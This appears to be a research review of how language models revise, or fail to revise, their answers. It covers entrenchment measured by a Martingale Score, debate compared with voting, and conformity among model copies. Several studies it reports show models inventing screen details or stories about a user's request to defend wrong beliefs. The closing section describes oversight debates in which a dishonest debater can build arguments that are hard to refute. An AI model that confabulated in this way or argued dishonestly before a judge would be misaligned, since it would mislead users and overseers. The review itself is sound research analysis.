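Because mathematics problems have one right answer, a second wrong attempt can look like a repeat of the first even when the errors are unrelated. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) used an open-ended task that let them classify each failure. They asked eight models, most of them reasoning models, to supply new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In a well-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents. Each new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an item already in the test.

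Three judge models checked the items. The original model was then told which of its items had failed, wrote an explanation and some advice for itself, and tried again. The pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. It could not have fallen, because only failed items were retried, much as the use of an answer key kept right answers from being changed in the early self-correction experiments. Asking for a replacement without any reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, so much of the gain probably came from having another try.

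Of the 567 retries that failed again, 484 (85.36%) failed in the same category as before. The 197 failed items had four retries each, or 788 in total, so roughly six in ten of all retries repeated the same category of failure.

Even 85% is less striking than it sounds, because a few kinds of failure were very common. If nearly every failure involved copying, for example, two unrelated failures would nearly always match. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated how often failures would match by chance by pairing them at random, keeping the actual mix of failures for each task and type of advice. The categories matched 74.69% of the time on average. The models therefore repeated the same kind of failure about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict, a gap too large to be explained by the random pairing.

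Plain retries that failed also repeated the same category 88.8% of the time, so reflection did not cause the repetition, but it did not prevent it either. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that belongs to the test, writing that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the test. When the item failed, it submitted the same riddle with the same justification. The model could state the rule against copying, but it wrongly assumed that the riddle fell outside the rule and did not check that assumption when it reflected.

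### Defending a wrong reading

Ding and colleagues followed wrong premises through much longer reasoning, using 293 failed attempts at the TuringSpace puzzles by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models, whose full reasoning can be read. For each attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the wrong belief that caused the failure, such as a misreading of the screen, and traced what happened to it. One of the researchers checked 50 of the cases and agreed with 92% of the labels.

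In 68% of the attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned it at some point in 89.4% of attempts but corrected it in only 6.5%. In almost all of those, the model saw its mistake only through external feedback that came too late, when the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

In 58 attempts the model worked out the correct answer or most of it, but in 36 of those it went back to its original belief. In one puzzle, a model correctly calculated where a falling block would land, then submitted the square it had picked at the start because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

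In 74% of the failed attempts, the model also reported something that was not on the screen and that supported its belief. The share rose with the length of the reasoning, from 58% in the shortest quarter of attempts to 85% in the longest. Difficult puzzles may cause both long reasoning and invented details, so the trend doesn't prove that thinking longer makes a model invent more. But the trend does mean that a long and detailed defence of an answer is weak evidence for it.

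Ding and colleagues examined only failed attempts, so the 6.5% figure is not a recovery rate. A model that corrects its belief in time will usually solve the puzzle, which keeps that attempt out of the sample. The same three models succeeded in 82 other attempts, some of which may also have begun with a wrong belief. The analysis excluded the stronger proprietary models because their full reasoning isn't available.

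Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered the internal activity of reasoning models so that they falsely believed the user had asked for something else. One model, asked for a haiku about a cellphone, reasoned about quarks and wrote a haiku about a quark. Across four models, 99% of the poems were on the planted topic. When the prompt also contained a warning that named the real topic, only 3% of the poems were about the real topic alone.

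The models mentioned the warning in their reasoning but reinterpreted it to fit the belief, as happened with contrary evidence in TuringSpace. In 46% of its responses to that warning, a 7-billion-parameter model made up a story about the user, for instance that the user had first asked for one topic and then switched to the other.

The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Ou drew only three samples for each combination of model, topic and warning. The three were nearly always alike, so the 96 poems behind each percentage amount to about 32 independent results. The alteration also differed from an ordinary mistake because it changed the model's own record of what the user wanted, which the model would normally check its work against. When Ou instead put the false request into the prompt as plain text, the same warning did correct it. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show how often a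 model would keep an error in its written reasoning.

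## Belief change on questions without an answer key

Reasoning models mostly confirm their first answers, and in mathematics an answer key lets us identify which of the confirmed answers were wrong. Many questions have no answer key. Nobody can yet check a forecast of next year's election, and no fact settles whether a city should ban cars. If a model becomes much more confident while reasoning about such a question, it may have found good evidence, or it may only have produced arguments for its first answer.

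Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and, after a page of reasoning, says 80%. It may have recalled that the governing party has a large majority, which is a good reason to be surer. Or it may have listed only the arguments in favour. The vote won't show which happened, because a bill with a 60% chance passes more often than not, so a model that always exaggerated would usually look right. He and colleagues define belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to move further in the direction one already leaned, whatever the evidence, so it can be detected only across many questions.

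### What a rational change of mind looks like

Bayesian statistics, the theory of how to revise probabilities in light of evidence, supplies a standard for such a test. A rational reasoner's beliefs should behave like a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates this with two fair coins. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%. If the first coin lands heads, the chance rises to 50%, and if it lands tails, it falls to zero. The two results are equally likely, so the average of the new beliefs is still 25%. A reasoner who expects to become more confident in an answer after thinking it over should therefore already be more confident in it.

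The average change from the prior, the belief held beforehand, has to be zero, counting size as well as direction. This is usually shortened to the looser rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update from the prior. Augenblick and Rabin also describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If two days remain and the risk is 10% a day, his chance of winning is 81%. After the first day it will be 90% if he has avoided a gaffe and zero if he hasn't. The estimate has a 90% chance of rising, but the average is still 0.9 × 90% = 81%. A run of small increases therefore doesn't prove bias.

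### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues turn the principle into a number by fitting a straight line to many changes of belief:

Δ*b* = *M* · *b*(prior) + constant.

Here *b*(prior) is the probability before a change, Δ*b* is the change, and the slope *M* is the Martingale Score. Take three questions:

| Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
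| 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |

Between the first row and the last, the prior rises by 0.4 and the change rises by 0.2, so *M* = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The low estimate fell and the high one rose, which is the pattern of entrenchment. If the 0.3 had risen to 0.4 and the 0.7 had fallen to 0.6, *M* would be −0.5. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move against their initial leaning, as they do when someone overreacts to each new piece of evidence.

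A score of zero means that there is no linear relationship between the starting belief and the change. Even a model that added ten percentage points to every estimate would score zero, because the constant would absorb the increase, and so would a model that never changed its mind. A martingale also doesn't have to become more accurate. Under the assumptions of one theorem, debate between copies of a model leaves expected accuracy unchanged.

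### Forecasts, opinions and conference papers

He and colleagues calculated the score for three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, two websites where people predict events. The value questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For the third kind, the model read a paper's abstract and reviews and acted as the official who decides whether a machine learning conference should accept it.

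Six models, all from 2024 or 2025, reasoned either step by step (chain of thought) or in a debate, where two copies of the same model argued opposite sides. The researchers gave them either no system prompt, one that encouraged critical thinking, or one that told them to mention only arguments for their existing view. The models received no new outside information while reasoning, so the experiment resembles self-review without external feedback. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the answer after each step.

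These are the scores without a system prompt. An asterisk marks those that differ from zero at the usual 5% significance level.

| Model | Forecasts, chain of thought | Forecasts, debate | Opinions, chain of thought | Opinions, debate | Papers, chain of thought | Papers, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | −0.044 | 0.067* | 0.094 | 0.073* | 0.189* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021* | 0.056 | 0.050* | 0.085 | 0.068* | 0.037 |
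| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034* | −0.093 | 0.116* | 0.074 | 0.103* | 0.134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076* | −0.020 | 0.121* | 0.097 | 0.101* | 0.088 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035* | 0.008 | 0.142* | 0.090 | 0.089* | 0.117 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018* | 0.010 | 0.104* | 0.110* | 0.082* | 0.175* |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type had positive scores. Every model scored higher on opinions than on forecasts under every prompt, and the averages were 0.103 for opinions and 0.037 for forecasts. For papers, He and colleagues report an average of 0.086, but their individual scores average 0.057. The reported figure matches those scores only if the three negative ones count as positive. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the six, had the weakest overall tendency to entrench.

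The scores look small because each applies to a single step of reasoning. If every step had the average slope for opinions and pushed beliefs away from 50%, ten steps would move an estimate from 60% to about 77%. With the average slope for forecasts, ten steps would move it to only about 64%.

Debate seems to help with forecasts, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero and 12 were negative. He et al. conclude from a regression across all the data that debate reduces entrenchment. The results for papers don't fit that conclusion well, since debate had the higher score in 13 of 18 comparisons. A turn in a debate may also contain more argument than a paragraph of solitary reasoning, which makes scores per step hard to compare.

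The critical-thinking prompt told models to consider that they might be wrong and to be very cautious about reinforcing their beliefs. For forecasts with chain of thought, it lowered the average score from 0.031 to 0.018, while the one-sided prompt raised it to 0.062. Gemini's score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but GPT-4o's rose from 0.002 to 0.016. The average fell only slightly on opinions, from 0.100 to 0.095, and did not fall on papers. Across the whole experiment, He and colleagues found no significant difference between the critical-thinking prompt and no prompt.

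### Entrenchment and forecast error

A predictable change of belief is a fault only if it makes judgements worse, which can be checked for forecasts once the outcomes are known. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

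*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a constant forecast can get a good Brier score when most outcomes go the same way. For example, if only one event in ten happens, answering 10% to every question scores 0.09.

He and colleagues compared Brier scores across combinations of model, prompt and method, each with more than 100 questions. Combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero made worse forecasts. With chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one worse than 0.25. The link remained when they controlled for the type of question, the method, the model and the prompt. This is a correlation, and something else, such as weak knowledge of current affairs, could cause both the entrenchment and the errors. They concede that they did not demonstrate the link for papers, and suggest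 that acceptance decisions are too noisy to use as the truth.

Reasoning did not make forecasts worse overall. Belief changes tended to go slightly towards the true outcome, except under the one-sided prompt. Reasoning can therefore help a model somewhat even if the model still favours its first view too strongly.

### Whose belief the score measures

He and colleagues used a judge because models' own statements of confidence are unreliable. But they told the judge to give its own assessment as an independent observer, not to estimate the confidence of the model whose reasoning it was reading. The first entry was the judge's opinion before reading any of the reasoning. So the score partly measures how the text would sway a reader. This matters to someone relying on the answer, but a persuasive text doesn't necessarily mean the model is entrenched.

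The difference could explain why the three negative chain-of-thought scores all came from the one-sided prompt on papers, which should have produced the strongest entrenchment. If the judge leaned towards accepting a paper and the model argued only for rejection, the judge's estimate would move away from its starting point even though the model's view did not change.

The researchers tested whether the choice of judge mattered. GPT-4o's ratings had correlations (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who rated 20 and 18 problems. The researchers consider judge bias a highly unlikely explanation for their results. The agreement is good evidence that the ratings are not peculiar to GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence about the small step-to-step changes that the score depends on, because two judges can agree that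 one forecast is confident and another is doubtful while disagreeing about which paragraph changed the odds.

### Noise and badly calibrated priors

Random error in the ratings pushes the slope down. Suppose the right reading of a belief is 70% and the judge happens to put it at 75%. The next reading will probably be lower, which looks like a retreat from a high starting point. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of the effect. If true beliefs have variance *V* and the rating errors are independent with variance *σ*², a perfectly rational reasoner will appear to have a slope of

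−*σ*² / (*V* + *σ*²).

If beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and rating errors have a standard deviation of 5, the bias is −0.0025 / 0.0425, or about −0.06. That is larger in magnitude than the average score for forecasts. He and colleagues do not discuss this bias. It can't explain their positive scores, and it may mean that entrenchment was stronger than they reported. But it could account for some of the negative scores in debate, and it could make one setting look better than another just because its text was harder for the judge to rate. The actual size of the bias is unknown because the judge rated all the steps of a text at once, so its errors may have carried over from one step to the next and partly cancelled out.

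Akke and colleagues correct for independent noise by using the reading from one step earlier:

corrected *M* = Cov(Δ*b*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁) / Cov(*b*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁).

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The error in the earlier reading does not affect the later change, so it no longer creates a false slope. In a simulation of a rational reasoner with noisy ratings, the original formula gave −0.035 and the corrected one gave 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the noise problem during a search for bugs, but its proposed fix was incomplete.

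*M* can also be nonzero when a model sensibly corrects a badly calibrated prior. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. In the worked example, the model moved from 0.3 to 0.2 and from 0.7 to 0.8. Suppose that events it first rates at 30% really happen 20% of the time, and events it first rates at 70% happen 80% of the time. Its first estimates were too close to 50%, and thinking longer corrected them. The expected Brier score on those questions improves from 0.17 to 0.16, yet *M* is still 0.5. If the first estimates were instead overconfident, a sensible correction towards 50% would give a negative slope.

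He et al. cite Molavi (2021), *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, for the view that the martingale property defines rational updating. Molavi's result covers only people with correct beliefs about how likely they are to see each kind of evidence, which weakens the claim that a positive score proves irrationality. In his example, everyone starts at 50%, a quarter of them move to 80%, and the rest become certain. They could still be following Bayes' rule if they had expected a roughly 44% chance of evidence for the opposite conclusion, which never came. Their beliefs would then have moved the same way because they had wrong expectations about the evidence, not because they were defending a prior.

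*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) similarly argues that a slope of this kind cannot by itself measure skill at updating. Comparing a change with its starting value is a statistical method known to mislead, and one older remedy is to compare the change with the average of the starting and final values.

He and colleagues do not examine how calibration affects their score, but their forecast results offer some evidence. If positive scores came mainly from models correcting underconfident estimates, higher scores should accompany better forecasts. With chain of thought, where every forecast score was positive, higher scores accompanied worse forecasts. Some of the slope may still be harmless correction, particularly for opinions, which have no outcome to check against.

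### When evidence arrives from outside

He and colleagues left the study of outside evidence for future work. Akke and colleagues had five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, plan a series of experiments in chemistry and protein design. After each batch, the models saw the results and chose what to try next. Their Martingale Scores were negative in every setting, even with the noise correction, which means they overreacted to new data. They overreacted most in the first update, when their beliefs moved about three times as far as in later ones.

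The two findings are compatible because one group studied models adding to their own text and the other studied models receiving measurements. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't conclude from the comparison that newer models have stopped entrenching. Human forecasters can overreact too. Augenblick and Rabin found that a group of more than three thousand moved their estimates about 20% more than the resulting gain in certainty justified.

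Outside evidence does not always overcome a model's first view. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking reduced the bias in Qwen3-32B. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reported better results for recent reasoning models, which could update their beliefs effectively without the elaborate scaffolding that earlier models needed. Its tasks included a game of guessing an animal by asking questions.

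Two forecasting agents in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) researched the same 229 questions. One agent's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded estimates. The other's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

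## Debate between copies of a model

A model that reviews its own answer usually confirms it. Another copy of the same model may have reached a different answer by chance, which gives the first copy an alternative to compare with its own. Researchers hoped that copies would catch one another's mistakes by exchanging answers.

### Two procedures called debate

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own to try to reach a better one. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with ChatGPT in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In another form of debate, two opponents argue for different answers to help a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, recognise the right one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to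 supervise AI systems more capable than their overseers.

Copies that exchange answers are free to agree, so they may all settle on the same mistake. Opponents arguing before a judge have to keep disagreeing, and the danger is that the judge believes the wrong one. Results for one procedure are therefore weak evidence about the other. Experiments on voting and conformity are relevant to the exchange of answers, and experiments on judges' accuracy to oversight.

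*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) gave an early reason to prefer debate to solitary reflection. It described "degeneration of thought", in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas when it reflects, even if the answer is wrong. To counter this, agents argued "tit for tat" while a judge ran the debate and drew out a final solution. The method belongs with the first procedure despite having a judge, because its purpose is a better answer. It worked well only when opposition was moderate and the judge could end the debate early.

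Du and colleagues mostly used three copies and two rounds of debate. They gave each copy the others' solutions and asked it to use them in an updated answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| One copy with reflection | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Vote among copies | 69.0 | 81.0 | – |
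| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |

Debate beat reflection on all three tests. In school mathematics, it led voting by four points, about the margin of error on each score, and it also generated more text. When Huang and colleagues later allowed both methods nine responses per question, voting scored higher.

A correct final answer can be hard to interpret because a copy may have followed the other copy's reasoning or simply adopted its answer. In one published example, two copies were asked how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly answered 595. The other first answered 225 and then, after reading the correct solution, 560. In the next round it wrote that it agreed with the other copy and answered 595. Du and colleagues also saw debates in which every copy started out wrong and the group still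 reached the right answer, which copying alone can't explain.

### Why debate may leave expected accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of debate's benefit comes from discussion and how much from having several answers to count. In their mathematical model, each copy has a weight for every possible answer. The probability that it gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total of all the weights. After each round, the copy adds one to an answer's weight for each time that answer appears among those it can see, including its own.

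Let *p* be a copy's probability of giving the right answer and *S* its total weight. Suppose it reads *n* answers from copies whose average probability of being right is *q*. Its expected probability after the round is

(*pS* + *qn*) / (*S* + *n*).

If *q* equals *p*, this simplifies to *p*. The theorem therefore requires a copy's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. Copies of one model that all read one another meet this condition, because they start with the same weights and add the same counts. Their belief in the right answer is then a martingale.

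Suppose five copies work on the coupon problem, and each assigns a weight of 2 to the right answer, $70, and a weight of 3 to the wrong answer, $64. Each has a 40% chance of being right, so on average two of the five will answer $70. Adding two to the first weight and three to the second gives 4 and 6, which keeps the chance at 40%. In a particular debate, four copies might answer $70 and raise the chance to 60%, or none might and lower it to 20%, but these changes cancel out over many debates.

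A martingale is desirable for a single rational reasoner, because it means the reasoner has no predictable tendency to talk itself into anything, but it is a bad sign in a method that is supposed to improve answers. A rational reasoner expects no average change in its own belief, while an observer who already knows the truth expects informative evidence to move that belief toward it. Suppose a reasoner gives a statement a 50% chance of being true and runs a test that is right 80% of the time. The reasoner will end up at 80% or 20%, and expects 50% on average. Someone who already knows that the statement is true expects the test to confirm it 80% of the time, so they expect the reasoner's belief to average 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. In the model of Choi and colleagues, even the observer who knows the right answer expects no change, so the exchange of answers carries no net information about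 which answer is right.

Debate can make the final answer less accurate than an immediate vote would, even if no copy gets worse on average. If five independent copies are each right 60% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, the majority is right about 68% of the time, and more voters would raise that figure. If the copies debate first and all end up agreeing, but each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 60% of the time. An independent vote still lowers accuracy on questions that most copies get wrong.

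Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting, using five copies of a model on seven tests. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a vote on the copies' first answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate scored higher than voting on some tests, such as one of everyday knowledge, where Qwen reached 85.7% with two rounds of debate and 83.0% with a vote. More rounds of debate usually lowered the score.

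The copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds, as the theorem predicts. The theorem fits Qwen's arithmetic results less well. There, a single copy scored 81.4%, the vote 99.0%, and the group 67.0% after three rounds. A score that far below a single copy's suggests that reading the other answers made the copies' answers worse, not just less independent. The theorem's model counts only answers, so it leaves out anything a copy might learn, or be misled by, in another's reasoning.

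### Debate against solitary review

In a debate, each copy sees the other copies' answers and also gets extra attempts at the problem. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated these effects using teams of ten copies. Each copy answered once and then revised twice, and the most common final answer became the team's answer. In the debate condition, each copy read the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In the first control, it saw only its own previous answer. In the second, it saw reasoning from unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text has an effect.

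The tests were GSM-Hard, a version of the school mathematics problems with large and unusual numbers, and a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | One copy, one answer | Debate | Solitary revision | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
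| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Solitary revision beat debate in all six cases, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, mostly because every copy had to read so much. Qwen did no better with relevant reasoning than with irrelevant reasoning, which counts particularly against the idea that copies check one another's work. However, the irrelevant text contained sound reasoning about other problems, so it may have helped with methods or formatting.

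The large gains over a single answer don't show that solitary self-review works, because every method's final score also benefits from a vote among ten copies. However, team accuracy tended to rise with each round of solitary revision, so revision probably accounts for some of the gains.

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard came from copies abandoning right answers after reading the other copies' responses. Copies with a right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time, while copies with a wrong answer corrected it 10.7% of the time. Qwen's copies abandoned right answers only 6.9% of the time and corrected wrong ones 18.8% of the time, yet its team still did worse than both controls. Bertalanič and Fortuna's explanation is that the copies came to share wrong answers, which the vote then selected. The controls may also have corrected more mistakes, which the debate rates don't measure.

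At least one copy of Ministral ended with the right answer in 53.0% of its GSM-Hard debates, but the team as a whole was right in only 20.7%. The researchers call this difference the oracle gap. It is a useful sign of lost knowledge in open-ended mathematics but is less informative on multiple-choice questions, because when ten copies choose among four options, at least one will often be right by luck.

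### Conformity and unanimous mistakes

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested debate in groups of three, using copies of one model or a mix of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. The groups' majority answers scored lower after two rounds of debate in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on everyday knowledge, though many of the changes were small. A group of two Llama copies and one Mistral lost 8.0 points on everyday knowledge, 8.2 on general knowledge and 6.8 on school mathematics, even though the stronger model had the majority. But a group with one copy of each model gained 5.6 points on general knowledge.

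The models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A right answer was most likely to be changed to a wrong one when no other model in the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues then told the models that they would receive a payoff for each right answer and should maximise their payoff. This did not significantly reduce the number of changes from right to wrong, and in many cases the number rose.

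Conformity can also make the copies' agreement weaker evidence, which accuracy may not show. If three copies reach the same answer independently, their agreement supports it, but if they read one another's responses first, they may all be repeating one copy's mistake. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing debate with a vote on the copies' first answers and with a reflection condition, in which each copy revised its answer the same number of times without seeing the others.

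| Model | Accuracy after debate, compared with the first vote | Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection | Unanimous groups that kept the original majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +7.4 points | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points | 83% |

The last column covers groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement. Debate mostly turned an existing majority into unanimity. The accuracy gains over the vote are more favourable than Choi and colleagues' results, but are about a point at most. The accuracy and unanimity figures exclude questions with any unreadable answer, because these would have counted unfairly against the first vote.

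Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent voters the three copies were worth. If *ρ* is the correlation between the copies' successes and failures, the number is

3 / (1 + 2*ρ*).

Three copies count as three voters if they fail independently (*ρ* = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (*ρ* = 1). On questions where the copies initially disagreed, they were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 with reflection. After those rounds of debate, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, so three matching answers provided little more evidence than one.

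A copy has often settled on its new answer before it writes any reasoning. The researchers took cases in which a copy changed its answer and forced it to answer before it had written any reasoning. For Qwen, this early answer matched the changed answer in 65.4% of changes made during debate, compared with 22.3% of those made during reflection. The gap was smaller for Llama (52.4% and 35.4%). Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore come after the change it appears to justify.

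The copies responded to more than the number of answers. In Qwen, another copy's reasoning had about twice as much influence as its answer alone. The influence also depended on how the prompt described the source. A good record on similar questions counted for more than the title of professor in all three models, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a source with no description. This is sensible if the description is true, but copies of the same model in a debate have no separate records to report.

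### Why harmful changes are hard to block

Hu pointed out in *One Axis, No Brake* (July 2026) that keeping the corrections while blocking the changes that spoil right answers requires knowing which answers were right to begin with. A change does harm exactly when it abandons a right answer, so any filter that reliably picked out harmful changes would also pick out the right first answers. A system that could do that would have much less need for debate.

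A filter's accuracy depends on how well the model's signals, such as its stated confidence or internal activity, separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Hu measured this with AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect signal. Across six families of models, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter set to catch about 95% of the harmful revisions also blocked most of the helpful ones. Altering the models' internal activity changed how often they revised, but harmful and helpful revisions rose and fell together.

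Hu's definition counts every change away from a wrong answer as beneficial, although the new answer may also be wrong. More importantly, the models in these experiments saw how many others had chosen each option, and sometimes the average confidence of those others, but no arguments. The experiments isolate social pressure well, but they don't show how much a copy could learn from a sound argument. Such an argument might show the copy that its first answer was wrong, and so make a better filter possible.

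Without arguments, the starting majority largely determined the outcome. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, groups reached a correct consensus in 71% to 100% of cases when most agents began with the right answer and in 0% to 32% when most began with a wrong one, depending on the run. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. A panel that unanimously gave a wrong answer caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a mixed panel, so it helps to avoid showing copies agreement manufactured by the system.

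### Breaking the neutral result

The theorem assumes that the copies start alike and that every answer adds the same weight. Changing either assumption can help. Choi and colleagues first tested an ideal that is impossible in practice, in which a copy that gave the right answer never changed it. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen's score on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. They then tested two realistic versions. In one, a copy kept its answer when the majority shared it. In the other, a copy switched to the majority answer 30% of the time. Both did better than ordinary debate, but with two rounds they averaged about 76.3%, slightly below the simple vote.

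Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, proposed more diverse starting answers and better use of confidence. To make the starting answers more diverse, the model writes ten, and a program selects five that include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of Qwen's debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%. But the selection can weaken a correct majority. If seven of the ten answers give the correct price of $70 and the other three each give a different wrong price, the selected five will include $70 only twice.

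Diverse answers alone beat the five-way vote on most tests, but lost to it by about two points on the full set of MMLU questions for both models. The method also draws twice as many first answers as the vote. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the diversity of the first answers and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Even the larger correlation accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in that gain.

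The theoretical case for using confidence is stronger. If more confident answers are more often right and copies give them more weight, expected belief in the right answer rises with each round. In the coupon example, suppose that each right answer adds two to its weight and each wrong one adds one. If two of the five answers are right, the weights go from 2 and 3 to 6 and 6, and belief in $70 rises from 40% to 50%. The condition is hard to meet because models tend to be overconfident when they are wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the copies to state calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 and to use one another's scores.

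With both changes, Qwen scored 93.2% on school mathematics, compared with 90.8% for a vote and 84.7% for ordinary debate. On GPQA, which was not used in training, it scored 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for the vote. Training alone doesn't explain these gains, because a version trained to pick the best answer without the reward for calibration did worse than the full method in 15 of 16 comparisons.

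*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models to judge the solutions they read. It added a term to the theorem for a copy's own criticism of the debate. The copy's belief in the right answer rises if this criticism gives that answer a larger share of the new weight than the copy already gave it. The effect shrinks each round because the new weight is smaller relative to the accumulated weight. The copies' answers also become more alike, so a vote among them becomes less useful.

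In training, the model wrote several solutions to a mathematics problem, read two of them and answered again, and it was rewarded for correct answers at both stages. The researchers then ran one round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the average score went from 54.2% on the first vote to 53.6% after debate. With debate training that paired the two most common answers, it rose from 56.7% to 61.6%. On most of the tests, further rounds raised scores at first and then lowered them.

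This is good evidence that copies can learn to benefit from reading rival solutions, at least when the training problems have checkable answers. It doesn't show whether debate is the best use of the effort. Voting among separate answers from the same trained model averaged 65.0%, with four answers on the easiest test and 32 on the others. The vote used more answers than the debate, and the two methods weren't matched for computation.

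### Arguing before a judge

The theorem about copies does not show whether a judge can tell which of two opponents is right. For that, Irving and colleagues relied on an analogy with the theory of computation. If both debaters played perfectly, a judge with limited time could in principle decide very hard questions, because each debater would expose any flaw in the other's case. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Their analysis assumed that judges were limited but made no errors, and that debaters had unlimited computing power.

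Real debates may not reward honesty so reliably. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that Barnes and Christiano found in experiments with human debaters. The dishonest side can build a long, complicated argument that the honest side knows is wrong but can't refute briefly.

Early tests gave mixed results on whether debate helps judges. One- and two-turn debates about the contents of short stories made no significant difference. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then found that debate did help. Their debates were longer, and judges could ask questions but could not read the story at all, while the debaters could read it and quote from it.

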